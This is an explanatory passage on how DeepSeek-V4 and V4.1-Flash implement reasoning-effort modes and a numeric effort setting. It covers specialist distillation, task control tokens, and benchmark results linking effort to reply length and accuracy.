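According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for three modes: no reasoning, high effort and maximum effort. It trained each specialist with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, using a length penalty and context window chosen for its mode. DeepSeek then distilled more than ten specialists, including experts in different subjects, into one model.

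The final model learns to imitate a different target in each mode, as in conditional supervised fine-tuning, but it trains on its own samples, and reinforcement learning has already shaped the targets. At maximum effort, the software also adds an instruction to reason thoroughly, "with no shortcuts permitted", so the effect of that setting comes from a mixture of training and ordinary instruction-following.

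DeepSeek-V4 also has special tokens for small tasks that accompany a conversation. One makes the model write a title, and another makes it decide whether the user's question needs a web search. These control tokens select a task instead of a style or level of quality. With them, DeepSeek doesn't need to run a second model for these tasks and can reuse the computation already done on the prompt.

A later model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, replaced the named modes with a number. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) quotes the line that sets it, which reads "Reasoning Effort: 75" and gives the range as 1 to 100. Training one specialist per value would be impractical, so DeepSeek probably used a different recipe or trained the model on a few values and had it learn to interpolate between them.

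The number gives fine control over length. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that raising it from 25 to 100 made replies 2.0 to 3.1 times as long on eight benchmarks. On AIME 2026, the average reply grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens. Accuracy also rose smoothly across the eight benchmarks. In agentic coding tasks, higher settings still produced more tokens, but success was only loosely related to the setting.

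*GameASG-Bench* (2026) independently tested the earlier DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 47 game-programming tasks and found a similar result. The model completed 7 tasks at low effort, 19 at high and 18 at maximum, while its average reasoning rose from about 38,000 tokens to 138,000 and then 189,000. The one-task drop from high to maximum could easily be chance, but the extra 51,000 tokens per task brought no clear benefit.
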